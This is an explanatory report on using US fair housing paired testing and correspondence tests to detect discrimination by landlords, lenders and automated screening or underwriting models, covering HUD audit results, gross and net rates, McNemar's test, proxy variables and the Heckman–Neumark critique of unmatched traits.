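# Paired Testing from US Fair Housing Enforcement as a Method for Auditing AI Decision Systems

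## Paired testing and automated housing and credit decisions

Paired testing detects discrimination by comparing how the same landlord, estate agent or lender treats two people who approach it separately. The two match on everything relevant except one legally protected trait, such as race, sex or disability. Private fair housing groups and government agencies in the United States have used the method for decades. Software now does much of the work that testers used to watch people do, such as choosing who sees an advertisement, answering questions, scoring rental applicants and assessing mortgage files.

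*Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) describes an ordinary case from a study for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Two men of similar age, one white and one Hispanic, each posed as a renter whose income clearly qualified him for the advertised apartment. The white tester arrived first and asked for a two-bedroom unit. The agent showed him a two-bedroom and a one-bedroom apartment and gave him application information for both. Two hours later, the Hispanic tester came to the same office and was told that nothing was available. Each man wrote an account of his visit without consulting the other.

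*What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) divides a paired test for research into six steps. Organisers choose testers with no unusual traits that might affect their treatment, train them, and draw a random sample of advertised homes. They assign each pair an income and household that fit the home, so a tester's profile changes from one test to the next. The testers contact the agent separately, close together in time but not close enough to raise suspicion, and ask about the advertised home and others like it. Each tester then fills in a form alone, and a manager usually checks it with them. A coordinator compares the two accounts, and because neither tester knows what the other heard, they cannot adjust their accounts to fit.

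Researchers cannot assign race to testers at random, so two testers with identical paper profiles may still differ in manner or in some other way that an agent notices. Oh and Yinger record a disagreement over how much this matters. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that unmatched traits could seriously bias the results in either direction, while Yinger thought this unlikely. Chance can also cause two testers to be treated differently. Turner and James (2015), in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*, give the examples of an apartment being rented between the two visits and an agent who is in a rush to get home and shows the late-afternoon customer fewer places.

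### What the law forbids

The two most important federal statutes here are the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The Fair Housing Act, as amended, forbids discrimination in selling, renting or financing homes because of race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability or familial status (broadly, having children in the household). It also gives everyone a right to truthful information about whether a home is available, which paired testers can check. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors from discriminating against applicants because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or certain other factors, and lets applicants who are refused credit learn the specific reasons.

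Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. At Peachtree Apartments in Clanton, Alabama, testers from a local fair housing centre found that management required only prospective Hispanic tenants to document their immigration status. Oh and Yinger report that HUD brought a case in 2012 and the owner settled.

Disparate impact occurs when a rule that does not mention a protected trait causes unjustified harm to a group with that trait. For example, a landlord might reject every applicant with a criminal or eviction record. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Rental Housing* (2025) that advocacy groups raised this example. They argued that such a rule may harm Black and Hispanic applicants most because they appear in criminal and housing courts in disproportionate numbers. If the landlord cannot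 justify the rule, it may be unlawful even though he applies it to everyone.

A paired test is good at catching disparate treatment and nearly blind to disparate impact. Send that landlord one Black and one white tester, each with the same old eviction filing, and he turns both away. The forms match, and the test shows nothing wrong. (Federal agencies have meanwhile retreated from disparate impact: HUD proposed dropping its regulations on it in January 2026, as Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, and the consumer finance regulator now reads the credit statute as not authorising such claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).)

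### Measuring a market and building a case

Paired tests are used for both research and enforcement. A research audit measures discrimination across a market, so it needs a representative sample of providers, a fixed script and forms whose results can be combined. An enforcement test gathers evidence against one provider. Its organisers can adapt the procedure to the circumstances, because a trial court is more interested in what happened between specific people than in general patterns.

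HUD's 2012 audit used more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas, while the Justice Department ran only three in 2013 at Baldwin Commons, an apartment complex in Pittsburgh, after a complaint about its owner and leasing agent. Staff showed white testers apartments and offered to rent to them, but told Black testers that the same apartments were unavailable. According to Oh and Yinger, the case ended in a court-approved settlement with a $15,000 civil penalty. Enforcement groups usually give the tester from the disadvantaged group slightly better qualifications, so that the provider can't claim the other tester was better qualified.

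Turner and James explain that researchers give HUD the individual test results from its recent audits on the understanding that nobody will use them as evidence against a named provider, but HUD may use them to decide where to send enforcement testers next.

### From civic groups to federal studies

Paired testing is older than the statutes it is used to enforce. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes how civic organisations worked with researchers to document discrimination in the 1940s and 1950s. They had no civil rights law to invoke, so they needed facts to persuade people.

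Oh and Yinger trace the earliest published account of a housing audit to the Committee on Civil Rights in East Manhattan, which had already tried the technique on restaurants. In November 1953 and March 1954, its testers visited 27 firms. A Black tester went in first and a white tester followed with an identical request. The committee found discrimination at 22 of the firms. In Los Angeles in 1955, a white couple and, shortly afterwards, a Black buyer visited 12 brokers in a new residential area of 12,000 homes, and all 12 brokers discriminated.

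New York City's ban on discrimination in private housing, which took effect in 1958, gave civil rights groups a law to enforce. In August 1960 the local branch of one such group, the Congress of Racial Equality, took up the case of a Black family who had been told that the Brooklyn apartment they wanted was gone. For five days, white callers were told that the apartment was still available, while callers who said they were Black were told that it had been rented. In Chicago, testers had documented 121 cases of discrimination by July 1966. The 1968 Act then let private fair housing groups sue, and testing spread quickly among them.

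The federal government was slower to adopt testing, and not very consistent about it. In the spring of 1977 HUD's research office ran the first national audit, with 3,264 tests in 40 metropolitan areas. A year later the head of GAO reported that HUD officials were still reluctant to use testing in enforcement, because some people saw it as harassment. The Justice Department did not start its own testing programme until 1992.

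By then there was a cheaper variant, the correspondence test, in which organisers send written inquiries from invented people and signal the trait with a name or a statement. British researchers used it on employers in 1970, and it became common in housing once advertisements moved online. It avoids differences in testers' manner, since organisers can assign names to messages at random. However, it covers less of the process because it records only the first reply. It is also the most natural version to use on software, which often receives only text.

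### Where software now enters

Consider somebody looking for a home today. Software may affect the outcome at several points, some of them before she has spoken to anyone.

The first is the advertisement. An owner uploads a listing and may choose an audience. The platform combines this with its data about users, such as their location or income, to decide who sees the listing. Each user sees only her own screen, so she has no evidence for a complaint when a home isn't shown to her. Turner and colleagues list differences in advertising first among the things a paired test misses.

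Next, the home seeker searches listings or asks a chatbot a question. The system uses her words, and perhaps her browsing history, to produce a ranked list or a written answer. Only the company can see the results everyone receives. The concern is steering, or directing people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of a protected trait. GAO's *Property Technology for Homebuying* (2025) warns that a chatbot may do this if its developers have not trained it to recognise references to race, religion or disability. Zillow, a property platform, built a tool that flags such language so that its developers can have the model rephrase the question or explain fair housing law. This precaution is sensible, but it complicates testing because a tester who states her race may end up testing the filter instead of the underlying model.

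The next stage is the inquiry, where paired testing has always been used most. The tester provides a name, a voice or a message and can see the result, such as an appointment or a list of available homes. A leasing chatbot, software that answers prospective tenants for a landlord, can now take the agent's place. The test still has to convey the tester's trait, but a chatbot may receive only a first name. In HUD's 2012 study, coders guessed each tester's race from the name and a recording of the voice, and renters whose race was easy to identify fared worse.

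The application requires much more information. *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), by the California advocacy group TechEquity, lists the usual contents as personal details, proof of income, references, and consent for the landlord to pull criminal, credit and eviction records. From this stage on, the file draws on real records, which an organiser cannot simply assign to a tester the way they can assign an income or a household.

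A renter's file often goes to a screening company, whose software may return a tenant-screening score, a number or recommendation computed from those records for the landlord. Some companies also use market data, other tenants' histories or social media profiles. Landlords can receive very little detail. Humber (2023), in *A Home for Digital Equity*, describes a Connecticut case in which a screening product called CrimSafe showed leasing staff only the words "Records Found" for a disabled man. The record was a dismissed charge of minor retail theft. In Massachusetts, two Black women lost apartments because their scores from another product, SafeRent, fell below the landlords' minimum. One of them had landlord references showing that she had paid her rent on time for sixteen years.

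Applicants usually see less of the screening process than landlords do. TechEquity surveyed more than 1,000 renters and 400 landlords in California. Almost two-thirds of the landlords had received a score or recommendation. Only 3% of the renters could name the company that screened them, and 76% named their landlord or property manager. These are self-reports, and TechEquity campaigns on the issue, but the gap is wide enough that a fair amount of error would not close it.

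Lenders use underwriting models to approve, refuse or price home loans. The dominant systems for American mortgages belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy loans from lenders. These systems use borrower data and an estimate of the property's value to show the lender whether the company would buy the loan. In September 2025, GAO reported that neither company used AI to make that finding, although machine learning contributed to some of the inputs, and that AI was not yet widely used for mortgage credit decisions. Some lenders also run private systems that use more data. Refused borrowers are entitled to reasons, but lenders may struggle to give them when a complex model has shaped the result.

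Last, a person in principle makes the decision. The lender decides whether to give credit, whatever Fannie Mae's software returns. In the CrimSafe case, the federal trial court ruled for the vendor on the fair housing claim because landlords, who also set the product's criteria, made the final decisions. But TechEquity found that landlords often rely on the score alone. Landlords who do use judgement can treat applicants unequally despite an even-handed score, or be more lenient than a harsh score suggests. Applicants learn only whether the answer was yes or no, so a difference between two of them at this stage could come from the software, the landlord or both.

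A test at one of these points cannot detect discrimination at the others. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, even though substantial further discrimination occurred after the first callback. Housing has the same problem, and most of the steps now involve software. An auditor needs to know at which of these points anyone can present two matched applicants. If the results differ, the cause may be the trait, chance, or some record that nobody matched. If they do not differ, the system may have treated the two alike, the trait may never have reached it, or it may have applied a rule that excludes both.

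## Field tests of landlords, agents and lenders

HUD has sponsored four national paired-testing studies of the housing market, with fieldwork in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. The method changed enough over those thirty-five years that exact comparisons between the studies are risky.

The 1977 tests used only Black and white testers, who asked for a type of home in a general area rather than a particular advertised home. The Black tester always went first in rental tests, and the white tester always went first in sales tests. This fixed order was a flaw because somebody might take a home before the second tester asked about it, which would tend to hide discrimination in the rental tests and exaggerate it in the sales tests.

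The 1989 study ran 3,800 tests in 25 metropolitan areas. It added Hispanic testers, randomised the order of the testers' visits, and began each test with a specific home picked at random from the Sunday paper. The 2000 study ran 4,600 tests in 23 areas and added Asian and Native American testers. Its organisers also recorded some testers' real incomes and education, in case these were noticeable despite the assigned roles. Oh and Yinger report that adjusting for them made little difference to the results.

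Testers in both studies knew what the research was about. In 1989, one agent reacted visibly when he saw a Black tester get out of the car, then jumped into his own car and drove off. The trainers in 2000 prepared testers for such reactions so that they would not overreact and spoil the test.

The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, ran the 2012 study in a nationally representative sample of 28 metropolitan areas. HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) reports 8,047 tests, 4,838 rental and 3,209 sales. Each test paired a white tester with a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester of the same sex and similar age. The two phoned or emailed in random order for an appointment about a randomly chosen advertised home, and then tried to see whatever was available.

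Each tester recorded whether they got an appointment, whether the agent said anything was available, how many homes the agent mentioned and showed, the rent or price quoted, and how helpful the agent was. For the sales tests, researchers also compared the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods that agents recommended to each tester.

### Gross and net measures

Turning thousands of these forms into a rate of discrimination is hard because the gross and net rates can differ widely. Suppose that in 1,000 tests, agents treat the white tester better in 180, the minority tester better in 120, and both alike in 700. The gross rate is the share of tests in which the white tester did better, or 18%. The net rate subtracts the 12% in which the minority tester did better, which leaves 6%.

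The standard check on whether such a gap could be luck is McNemar's test. It ignores the 700 ties. If race made no difference, the other 300 tests should split roughly evenly, like 300 coin tosses. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

(180 − 120)² / (180 + 120) = 3,600 / 300 = 12

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of 12 or more about one time in 2,000. With only 100 tests in the same proportions, the statistic falls to 1.2, which could easily arise by chance. Research audits therefore need many tests. An enforcement case may have only three, and even if the white tester does better in all of them, coin tosses would give the same result one time in eight, so the case has to rest on what the agent said and did.

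The gross rate tends to overstate systematic discrimination because it includes every case in which the white tester was just luckier. The net rate tries to correct for this by assuming that luck favours both sides equally and cancels out, but it can also cancel out real discrimination in opposite directions. Two different markets could produce the counts above. In the first, luck favours 120 testers on each side and another 60 landlords discriminate against minority testers, so the net rate of 6% is right. In the second, luck plays no part, and 180 landlords prefer white tenants while 120 others, perhaps in mostly minority neighbourhoods, prefer minority tenants. The net rate is still 6%, but 18% of landlords discriminate against minority testers and another 12% discriminate against white testers.

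Researchers cannot distinguish these two markets from the counts. A third tester of the same race as one of the others would help by showing how often two people of the same race are treated differently. Three-person teams are expensive, though, and researchers rarely use them.

The gross and net rates can differ greatly. HUD published figures from the 2000 study on whether agents told Black and white homebuyers that the advertised home was available. Nationally, the white buyer did better in 15.8% of tests and the Black buyer in 15.1%. Quoting only the gross rate would suggest discrimination in about one test in six, but the net rate is 0.7 percentage points. In Austin, Texas, the figures for whether similar homes were available were 38.7% and 12.0%, and chance probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

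The choice between gross and net rates also mattered in politics. In 1986, HUD's general counsel told Congress that staff had extrapolated from the 1977 study to about 2 million acts of housing discrimination a year. He granted that statisticians might quibble, but said the number would be staggering even if it were wrong by half. For Black renters asking about available homes in 1977, the gross rate was 30% and the net rate 19%, so switching from gross to net could have cut such a total by more than a third.

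In 2012, Turner and colleagues gave the gross rates less weight than earlier national studies had, because 25 years of analysis suggested that those rates included a lot of random difference. They treated the net rate as a conservative lower bound. That seems right for judging a market, but a net rate near zero does not prove that nobody discriminated.

### What agents did in 2012

Agents rarely turned anyone away. Minority renters got appointments about as often as white renters did, and almost everyone who met an agent heard about at least one home. The exceptions were small. Agents were 1.8 percentage points more likely to tell Hispanic renters than white renters that nothing was available, and Black homebuyers were 2.4 points less likely than white homebuyers to get an appointment. In one sales test, the agent refused to meet the Black tester until she had talked to a lender, but gave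 the white tester an appointment without asking about prequalification.

Most of the difference lay in how many homes agents mentioned. *Minority Renters Face Discrimination in Housing Search* (2013), from the National Low Income Housing Coalition, an advocacy group, breaks down the rental visits. When the pair was Black and white, agents told the white tester about more homes in 27.5% of visits, the Black tester about more in 18.5%, and both about the same number in 54%. The net rate was therefore 9%, compared with about 13% for Hispanic renters and about 9% for Asian renters.

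The table below adds up the whole process, including missed appointments, and gives each group's shortfall against equally qualified white testers.

| Testers | Rentals told about | Rentals shown | Homes for sale told about | Homes for sale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
| Hispanic | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer | No significant difference | No significant difference |
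| Asian | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |

Black renters heard about one fewer home than white renters for every five visits, and Black and Asian buyers heard about one fewer than white buyers for every two. Home seekers would have almost no way of noticing this, because agents don't mention the homes they leave out.

Financial terms differed less. Agents quoted Black renters about $4 a month more than white renters, and Hispanic renters about $6 more. Agents were also more likely to tell white renters about rent incentives and negotiable deposits, and they asked Black renters about their credit standing more often.

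The results on steering are harder to interpret. When an agent showed the white buyer homes in whiter neighbourhoods than the Black or Asian buyer saw, the white share of residents differed by about 17 percentage points on average. But agents also did the reverse, by 14 to 15 points, and the average gap across all the tests was under two points. By net rates, agents recommended homes in whiter areas to the white buyer more often than to the Black buyer, by 4 percentage points in 2000 and 8 in 2012. Oh and Yinger point out that most of the homes in the sample were in mostly white areas, because integrated neighbourhoods are underrepresented in the newspaper advertisements from which the studies traditionally drew. A buyer who searches elsewhere may encounter more or less steering than these tests found.

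Turner and colleagues think their totals probably understate discrimination, since every tester was plainly well qualified. They cite a 1996 study of mortgage lending by William Hunter and Mary Beth Walker as evidence that applicants whose qualifications are less clear face more of it. In most of the cities, testers' assigned incomes were also higher than those of the average Black, Hispanic or Asian household. On the other hand, real home seekers can avoid agents with a bad reputation, while testers visit whichever agents are in the sample. The 1989 results also barely changed when Yinger reweighted them to match the real income distribution of minority households.

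### Four decades of results

The next table gives the results for Black testers on the two outcomes that all four studies measured. Each cell shows the gross rate followed by the net rate, in per cent. An asterisk marks a statistically significant net rate.

| Study | Renting: told advertised home available | Renting: saw more homes | Buying: told advertised home available | Buying: saw more homes |
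|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 30 / 19* | 27 / 6* | 21 / 10* | 38 / 10* |
| 1989 | 19 / 7* | 34 / 19* | 10 / 4* | 24 / 12* |
| 2000 | 12 / 4* | 23 / 7* | 16 / 1 | 43 / 12* |
| 2012 | 5 / 0 | 18 / 3* | 13 / −1 | 37 / 9* |

Agents largely stopped telling Black customers that an available home was gone, but they continued to show Black buyers fewer homes, at a net rate of 10% in 1977 and 9% in 2012. For Black renters, that rate rose to 19% in 1989, possibly because agents who had once turned them away were now showing them some homes, though fewer. It later fell. For Hispanic buyers, the rate fell from 13% in 1989 to about zero in 2000 and stayed there. Hispanic renters saw no such improvement, with net rates of 10%, 6% and 8%.

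The studies still found discrimination in 2012 because testers counted the homes they were told about and shown. An auditor who tested only for outright refusal would have concluded by then that the problem was solved.

Researchers have also looked for the causes of discrimination by studying when it rises in the national data. Some results fit plain prejudice among agents. In some analyses, older agents discriminated more and women less. Other results suggest that agents were protecting their business with prejudiced white customers. Oh and Yinger find the strongest evidence for statistical discrimination, which means treating a person according to a belief about their group. In one analysis of the 2000 data, agents put more effort into white customers as the asking price rose, but not into Black customers, apparently because they doubted that Black customers could afford expensive homes.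 Agents also showed Black customers cheaper homes than the ones those customers had asked about. This is illegal but may well be profitable, and a model trained to predict sales could reproduce the pattern without anybody intending it.

### Testing landlords by email

Correspondence tests let researchers drop the pairing. In a Swedish experiment in 2008, Ali Ahmed and co-authors sent one email to each of 1,032 landlords and compared average replies. Men with Arabic names were 15 to 23 percentage points less likely to get a callback than men with Swedish names. Landlords who get only one message are less likely to suspect a test. However, researchers can't tell how any particular landlord would have treated the other applicant, so they can't calculate a gross rate, and they need more emails to reach the same precision as a paired test.

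HUD used paired emails in a study of same-sex couples published in 2013, with 6,833 tests in 50 markets. Landlords favoured the heterosexual couple over a gay male couple in 15.9% of tests and over a lesbian couple in 15.6%. The net rates, which subtract the tests that favoured the same-sex couple, were smaller, and only the one for gay men was statistically significant. Same-sex couples fared slightly worse in states that banned this kind of discrimination, perhaps only because the states where it was worst were the ones that passed laws.

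*Racial Discrimination and Housing Outcomes in the United States Rental Market* (Christensen, Sarmiento-Barbieri and Timmins, 2021) reports the largest correspondence test of rental housing at the time. Between February and July 2020, software sent 25,428 inquiries about 8,476 online listings in the 50 largest metropolitan areas. Each day it picked three downtown and three suburban listings in each area. Each property manager then received three inquiries on separate days, one each under a Black, a Hispanic and a white name, in random order.

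*Discrimination During Eviction Moratoria* (Arefeva, Jowers and colleagues, 2024), a later reanalysis of the data, describes the set-up in more detail. The original researchers used eighteen names, chosen to signal race clearly and balanced by sex and by the level of maternal education each name suggests. (The next section discusses how well names signal race.) The rental platform filled in the same message each time, expressing interest and asking for a viewing. A reply counted only if the manager confirmed within seven days that the home was available. About 80% of replies came within a day.

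Managers replied to 60% of the messages from white names. The rate was 5.6 percentage points lower for Black names and 2.8 points lower for Hispanic names, or 9.3% and 4.6% lower in relative terms, according to *Quantifying Racial Discrimination in Major US Housing Markets*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. The gap for Black names was widest in Chicago, at 20.2 points, and the gap for Hispanic names was widest in Louisville, at 13.7. These two city figures are probably too high, because each is the largest of fifty noisy estimates and the sample averages about 170 listings per city. Even so, a gap of 20 points is hard to explain by noise alone.

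This seems to conflict with the 2012 study, in which Black renters got appointments about as often as white ones. But the two studies probably measured different behaviour, so the difference doesn't show that landlords got worse in eight years. The 2012 testers could phone as well as email, and they were trying to arrange a visit. The 2020 software sent one stock message per name and waited for a reply. A manager with a full inbox can ignore a message more easily than he can refuse somebody on the phone.

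Correspondence tests also don't show whether a missing reply affects who gets a home, since a real renter could write to someone else. Christensen and his co-authors therefore checked who later moved into the homes. Of the new tenants, 12% were Black, 11% Hispanic and 71% white. Where a manager had ignored the inquiry from the Black or Hispanic name, the next tenant was 17.3% less likely to be Black or Hispanic.

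This is better evidence than most correspondence tests can offer, but it is still indirect, because the invented renters were never going to move in. The check works only if managers who ignored an invented Black renter also ignored real ones, and some of the association could reflect who was looking for a home in each area. Matching addresses to people is also difficult. In their own match, Arefeva and colleagues found 87.3% of the addresses in a commercial database of address histories, but they could identify newly arrived renters at only 3,326, and 14% of those had several new households of different races.

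They were mainly interested in the eviction bans that many states imposed during the pandemic. While the bans were in force, managers replied to 57.4% of inquiries under white names and 51.3% of those under Black names. After a ban ended, the ratio of the Black reply rate to the white one rose by roughly 15% on a mid-range estimate, enough to close the gap. They suggest that landlords became more selective when they could no longer evict a tenant who stopped paying. However, the effect was clear only with a newer statistical technique designed for policies that end at different times. A conventional before-and-after comparison between states pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. If they are right, some of the racial gap measured in 2020 was due to that year's unusual conditions.

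*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) cites a 2025 correspondence test in Toronto by Akaabre, Hackworth and Keckesova. Black applicants got positive replies nearly twelve percentage points less often than white applicants, and the gap was widest in affluent neighbourhoods, whatever their racial make-up.

### Testing lenders

Lenders are harder to test than landlords. Testers posing as renters can just ask whether an apartment is available, but those posing as borrowers have to give a loan officer an income, debts, savings and a credit history, and a small mistake in any of these could explain why two testers got different answers. In the early 1990s, the National Fair Housing Alliance, an association of fair housing groups, sent testers to lenders in seven cities. In most of the cities, loan officers gave the minority testers less time and information and quoted them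 higher interest rates. The Alliance had picked lenders it already suspected, so the results cannot be generalized to the whole industry.

Turner, Freiberg and colleagues (2002) ran paired tests of mortgage lending for HUD, reported in *All Other Things Being Equal*. They first ran 78 trial tests in Orange County, California, and in New Orleans, trying out different stories on lenders, mortgage brokers, estate agents, builders' sales offices and mobile home dealers. They then used a single script for about 250 tests of mortgage lenders in Los Angeles and Chicago. Each tester posed as a first-time buyer and asked how much they could borrow, what price of house they could afford and which loans might suit them. In the script, both testers had enough income for a median-priced home, limited savings and minor credit problems, but the minority tester was always slightly better qualified.

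The researchers chose lenders to visit from federal records, which listed 515 mortgage lenders in Los Angeles. They dropped those with fewer than 90 applications a year, where two similar visitors might look suspicious, and then those without a local office open to ordinary customers. The remaining 67 handled about half of the city's recorded applications. In Chicago, the list shrank from 793 to 106.

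In one Los Angeles test, a white woman and a Black woman met with the same loan officer two days apart. He estimated that the white tester could borrow $332,500 and buy a $350,000 home. For the Black tester, his figures were $237,500 and $245,000. He gave only the white tester a complete application package.

In most tests, testers got equal treatment, or the differences favored each group about equally often. But in Chicago, lenders were more likely to deny basic information about loan amounts and house prices to Black testers than to white testers. They also told Black testers about fewer loans, gave them less advice and followed up less often. Lenders there quoted Hispanic testers lower loan amounts or house prices, told them about fewer loans and gave them less advice.

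The Los Angeles results were less consistent. Lenders gave Black testers less advice and more often pushed them towards loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. They more often denied Hispanic testers basic information, told them about fewer loans and followed up less. Turner, Godfrey and Ross later analysed the same tests in *Other Things Being Equal* and found that the overall pattern in Los Angeles did not differ statistically from equal treatment, so the Chicago finding is more secure. In Chicago, large lenders treated minority testers better than small ones did. Neither city's results can be generalized to the whole country.

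These tests stopped before an application. So did a correspondence experiment published in 2016 by the economist Andrew Hanson and three co-authors, who emailed mortgage loan officers for information, varied the name and credit score, and recorded the replies. The net rate of discrimination through non-response was 1.8%, and a Black name reduced the chance of a reply by about as much as a credit score 71 points lower. In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published matched-pair tests of small-business lending, in which Black and white testers visited bank branches and asked about a loan but did not apply. Bank staff less often encouraged the Black testers to apply and more often suggested other products to them.

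### Where every test stopped

The housing and lending tests all measure access and encouragement early in a transaction, which matter because someone who never hears about a home or loan cannot apply for it. But testers cannot lawfully put false information in an application (a later section explains why), so almost nobody has used paired testers to observe the final decision. Even the 2020 study observed outcomes only through other people's records. A tenant-screening score or underwriting model is usually applied after the stage that testers observe, and it matters most for applicants with little savings or blemished records, whom the 2012 study deliberately excluded.

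## What a matched comparison can prove about a model

A scoring model takes in a file and returns a decision, so the decision is a function, f(x, z). Here x stands for the applicant's qualifications, such as income and credit record, and z for the protected trait. Let f equal 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and let z equal 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one. A paired test holds x fixed, changes z and measures the paired difference:

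f(x, 1) − f(x, 0)

If the result is −1, the model approved the white applicant and refused a Black applicant with the same qualifications. If it is 0, both got the same answer.

Landlords usually learn a customer's race by meeting or hearing them, but a model may receive no information about it. Vecchione and colleagues point out that many algorithms used for high-stakes decisions do not take race or sex as an input. If a model receives neither z nor anything that signals z, its decision is a function of x alone, g(x). The paired difference is then g(x) − g(x), which is zero for every pair, so however many pairs a tester runs, the results show only that race did not reach the model.

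Deleting the field for race or sex does not guarantee this, because other inputs can signal the trait. Vecchione and colleagues cite a Reuters story about a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned. The tool marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", which revealed the applicant's sex.

### A rule that treats every pair alike

Suppose a screening rule approves anyone with a credit score of at least 650. Two matched testers with scores of 700 would both be approved, and two with scores of 600 would both be refused. The rule would treat matched testers the same at any score. Yet if it approves 700 of 1,000 white applicants and 450 of 1,000 Black applicants, the ratio of the Black approval rate to the white rate is 0.64.

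Both results are correct. The paired test compares two people with the same score, while the ratio compares two groups whose scores differ. A group's approval rate is the average of g(x) over its members' scores, so the rates can differ even though g is the same for everybody. This is the usual pattern in disparate impact cases. Earlier discrimination may also have lowered some applicants' scores, and a comparison at equal scores does not measure that effect.

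To calculate the ratio, an auditor needs a representative sample of applicants, their race, and either the decisions or a way to run their files through the model. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for the size of the sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the total number of applicants is about

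n = (2.8 × (σ₁ + σ₂) / gap)²

where σ is √(p(1 − p)) for a group with approval rate p. The gap of 25 percentage points in the example needs only about 115 applicants. A gap of 5 points, 70% against 65%, needs about 2,750. A screening company has that many files already, but an outside tester may not be able to get even 115.

The choice of sample matters as much as its size. The consultancy ORCAA audited an assessment tool from HireVue, a hiring software company, and reported no bias. Vecchione and colleagues object that the report gives no details of the dataset, so readers can't tell whether the finding would hold for the people who take the assessment.

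In a second version of the invented rule, the vendor also subtracts 40 points from anyone who lives in certain postcodes, where most residents are Black. The table shows the results for testers with a score of 670.

| Tester | Address outside the penalised postcodes | Address inside them |
|---|---|---|
| White | Approved (670) | Refused (630) |
| Black | Approved (670) | Refused (630) |

Two testers who share a postcode get the same answer. If each uses an address typical of their group, the white tester passes and the Black tester fails at every score from 650 to 689. So the result depends on whether the organisers matched the testers on postcode. The testers should share a postcode if it is a legitimate qualification, and so belongs in x, but not if it is a proxy for race, and so belongs with z.

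An auditor who can choose the address should run all four files. Comparing the white tester's two results isolates the penalty without varying anyone's race, but it does not show why the penalty exists. The penalty is disparate treatment if the vendor chose those postcodes because of who lives there, and it may still cause disparate impact if the vendor had some other reason. If 20 white and 120 Black applicants lose approval because of the penalty, the ratio drops from 0.64 to 0.49, even though testers who share a postcode still get identical answers.

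### Equal averages, unequal spread

In these examples the tester knows every input to the decision. In a field test, unmatched traits also affect the decision, and Heckman and Siegelman showed in their 1993 critique that these traits can mislead even when they are equal on average.

Suppose an employer accepts anyone whose total quality exceeds a threshold c. Total quality is the sum of a part that the organisers match, x*, and a part that they don't. The unmatched part follows a bell curve and averages zero in both groups, but it varies more in one group than in the other. The share of a group that passes is

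Φ((x* − c) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the unmatched part and Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Let σ be 1 for group A and 2 for group B.

| Position of the threshold | Group A passes | Group B passes |
|---|---|---|
| One unit above the matched quality | 16% | 31% |
| One unit below the matched quality | 84% | 69% |

Suppose an employer applies the same threshold to groups A and B and prefers neither, but the qualities that the audit doesn't match vary more in group B. An audit with weak testers would still appear to show discrimination against group A, because weak testers pass only if their unmatched qualities are unusually good, and more people in group B are at that extreme. An audit with strong testers would appear to show discrimination against group B, because strong testers fail only if their unmatched qualities are unusually bad, which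 is also more common in group B. At some thresholds, the difference in spread could also hide real discrimination.

In *Detecting Discrimination*, Heckman (1998) applied this argument to three hiring audits. In Washington, employers offered the job only to the white tester in 46 of 241 tests and only to the Black tester in 14. The corresponding figures were 19 and 9 of 197 tests in Chicago, and 7 and 12 of 145 in Denver. Heckman saw at most a slight preference for white applicants, and thought even this might come from the level of quality the organisers had chosen for their testers, a level studies rarely report.

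"Slight" seems the wrong word for Washington, where McNemar's test gives a value of 17, far more than chance would explain. Chicago falls just short of significance, and Denver is well short. But McNemar's test does not address Heckman's main point. If unequal spread produced the gap, more tests would measure the gap more precisely without showing that discrimination caused it.

### Neumark's correction

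Researchers mostly ignored the problem for years. In 2012, Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* showed how to correct for it if the applications vary in quality. The table above illustrates how this works.

When the testers improve from weak to strong, group A's pass rate rises from 16% to 84% and group B's from 31% to 69%. On the standard bell curve, group A moves from −1 to +1 and group B from −0.5 to +0.5. The same improvement moved group A twice as far, so group B's spread must be twice as large. After adjusting for that difference, both groups face the same threshold, and the estimate of discrimination is zero.

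In general, let β be the value of a qualification and γ the amount that the employer adds to or takes off a Black applicant's quality. The pass rates are then

- Black applicants: Φ((βx* + γ − c) / σ_B)
- White applicants: Φ((βx* − c) / σ_W)

With only one level of x*, a low pass rate for Black applicants could come from a negative γ or from a different σ. Testing at a second level lets us determine the ratio of the two groups' σ values, and from that γ.

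The method assumes that the employer uses a threshold, that the unmatched part follows a bell curve, and that a given qualification is worth the same for both groups. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If Black and white applicants went to schools of different quality, an extra year of education might be worth more for one group. An employer might also discount only the achievements of highly educated Black applicants. With several qualifications, a researcher can partly check this last assumption, because unequal spread should shrink all their effects in the same proportion.

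Neumark applied the correction to an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered over 1,300 job advertisements with invented résumés under typically Black or white names. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with white names and about three percentage points fewer of those with Black names. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, which would fit a wider spread among Black applicants.

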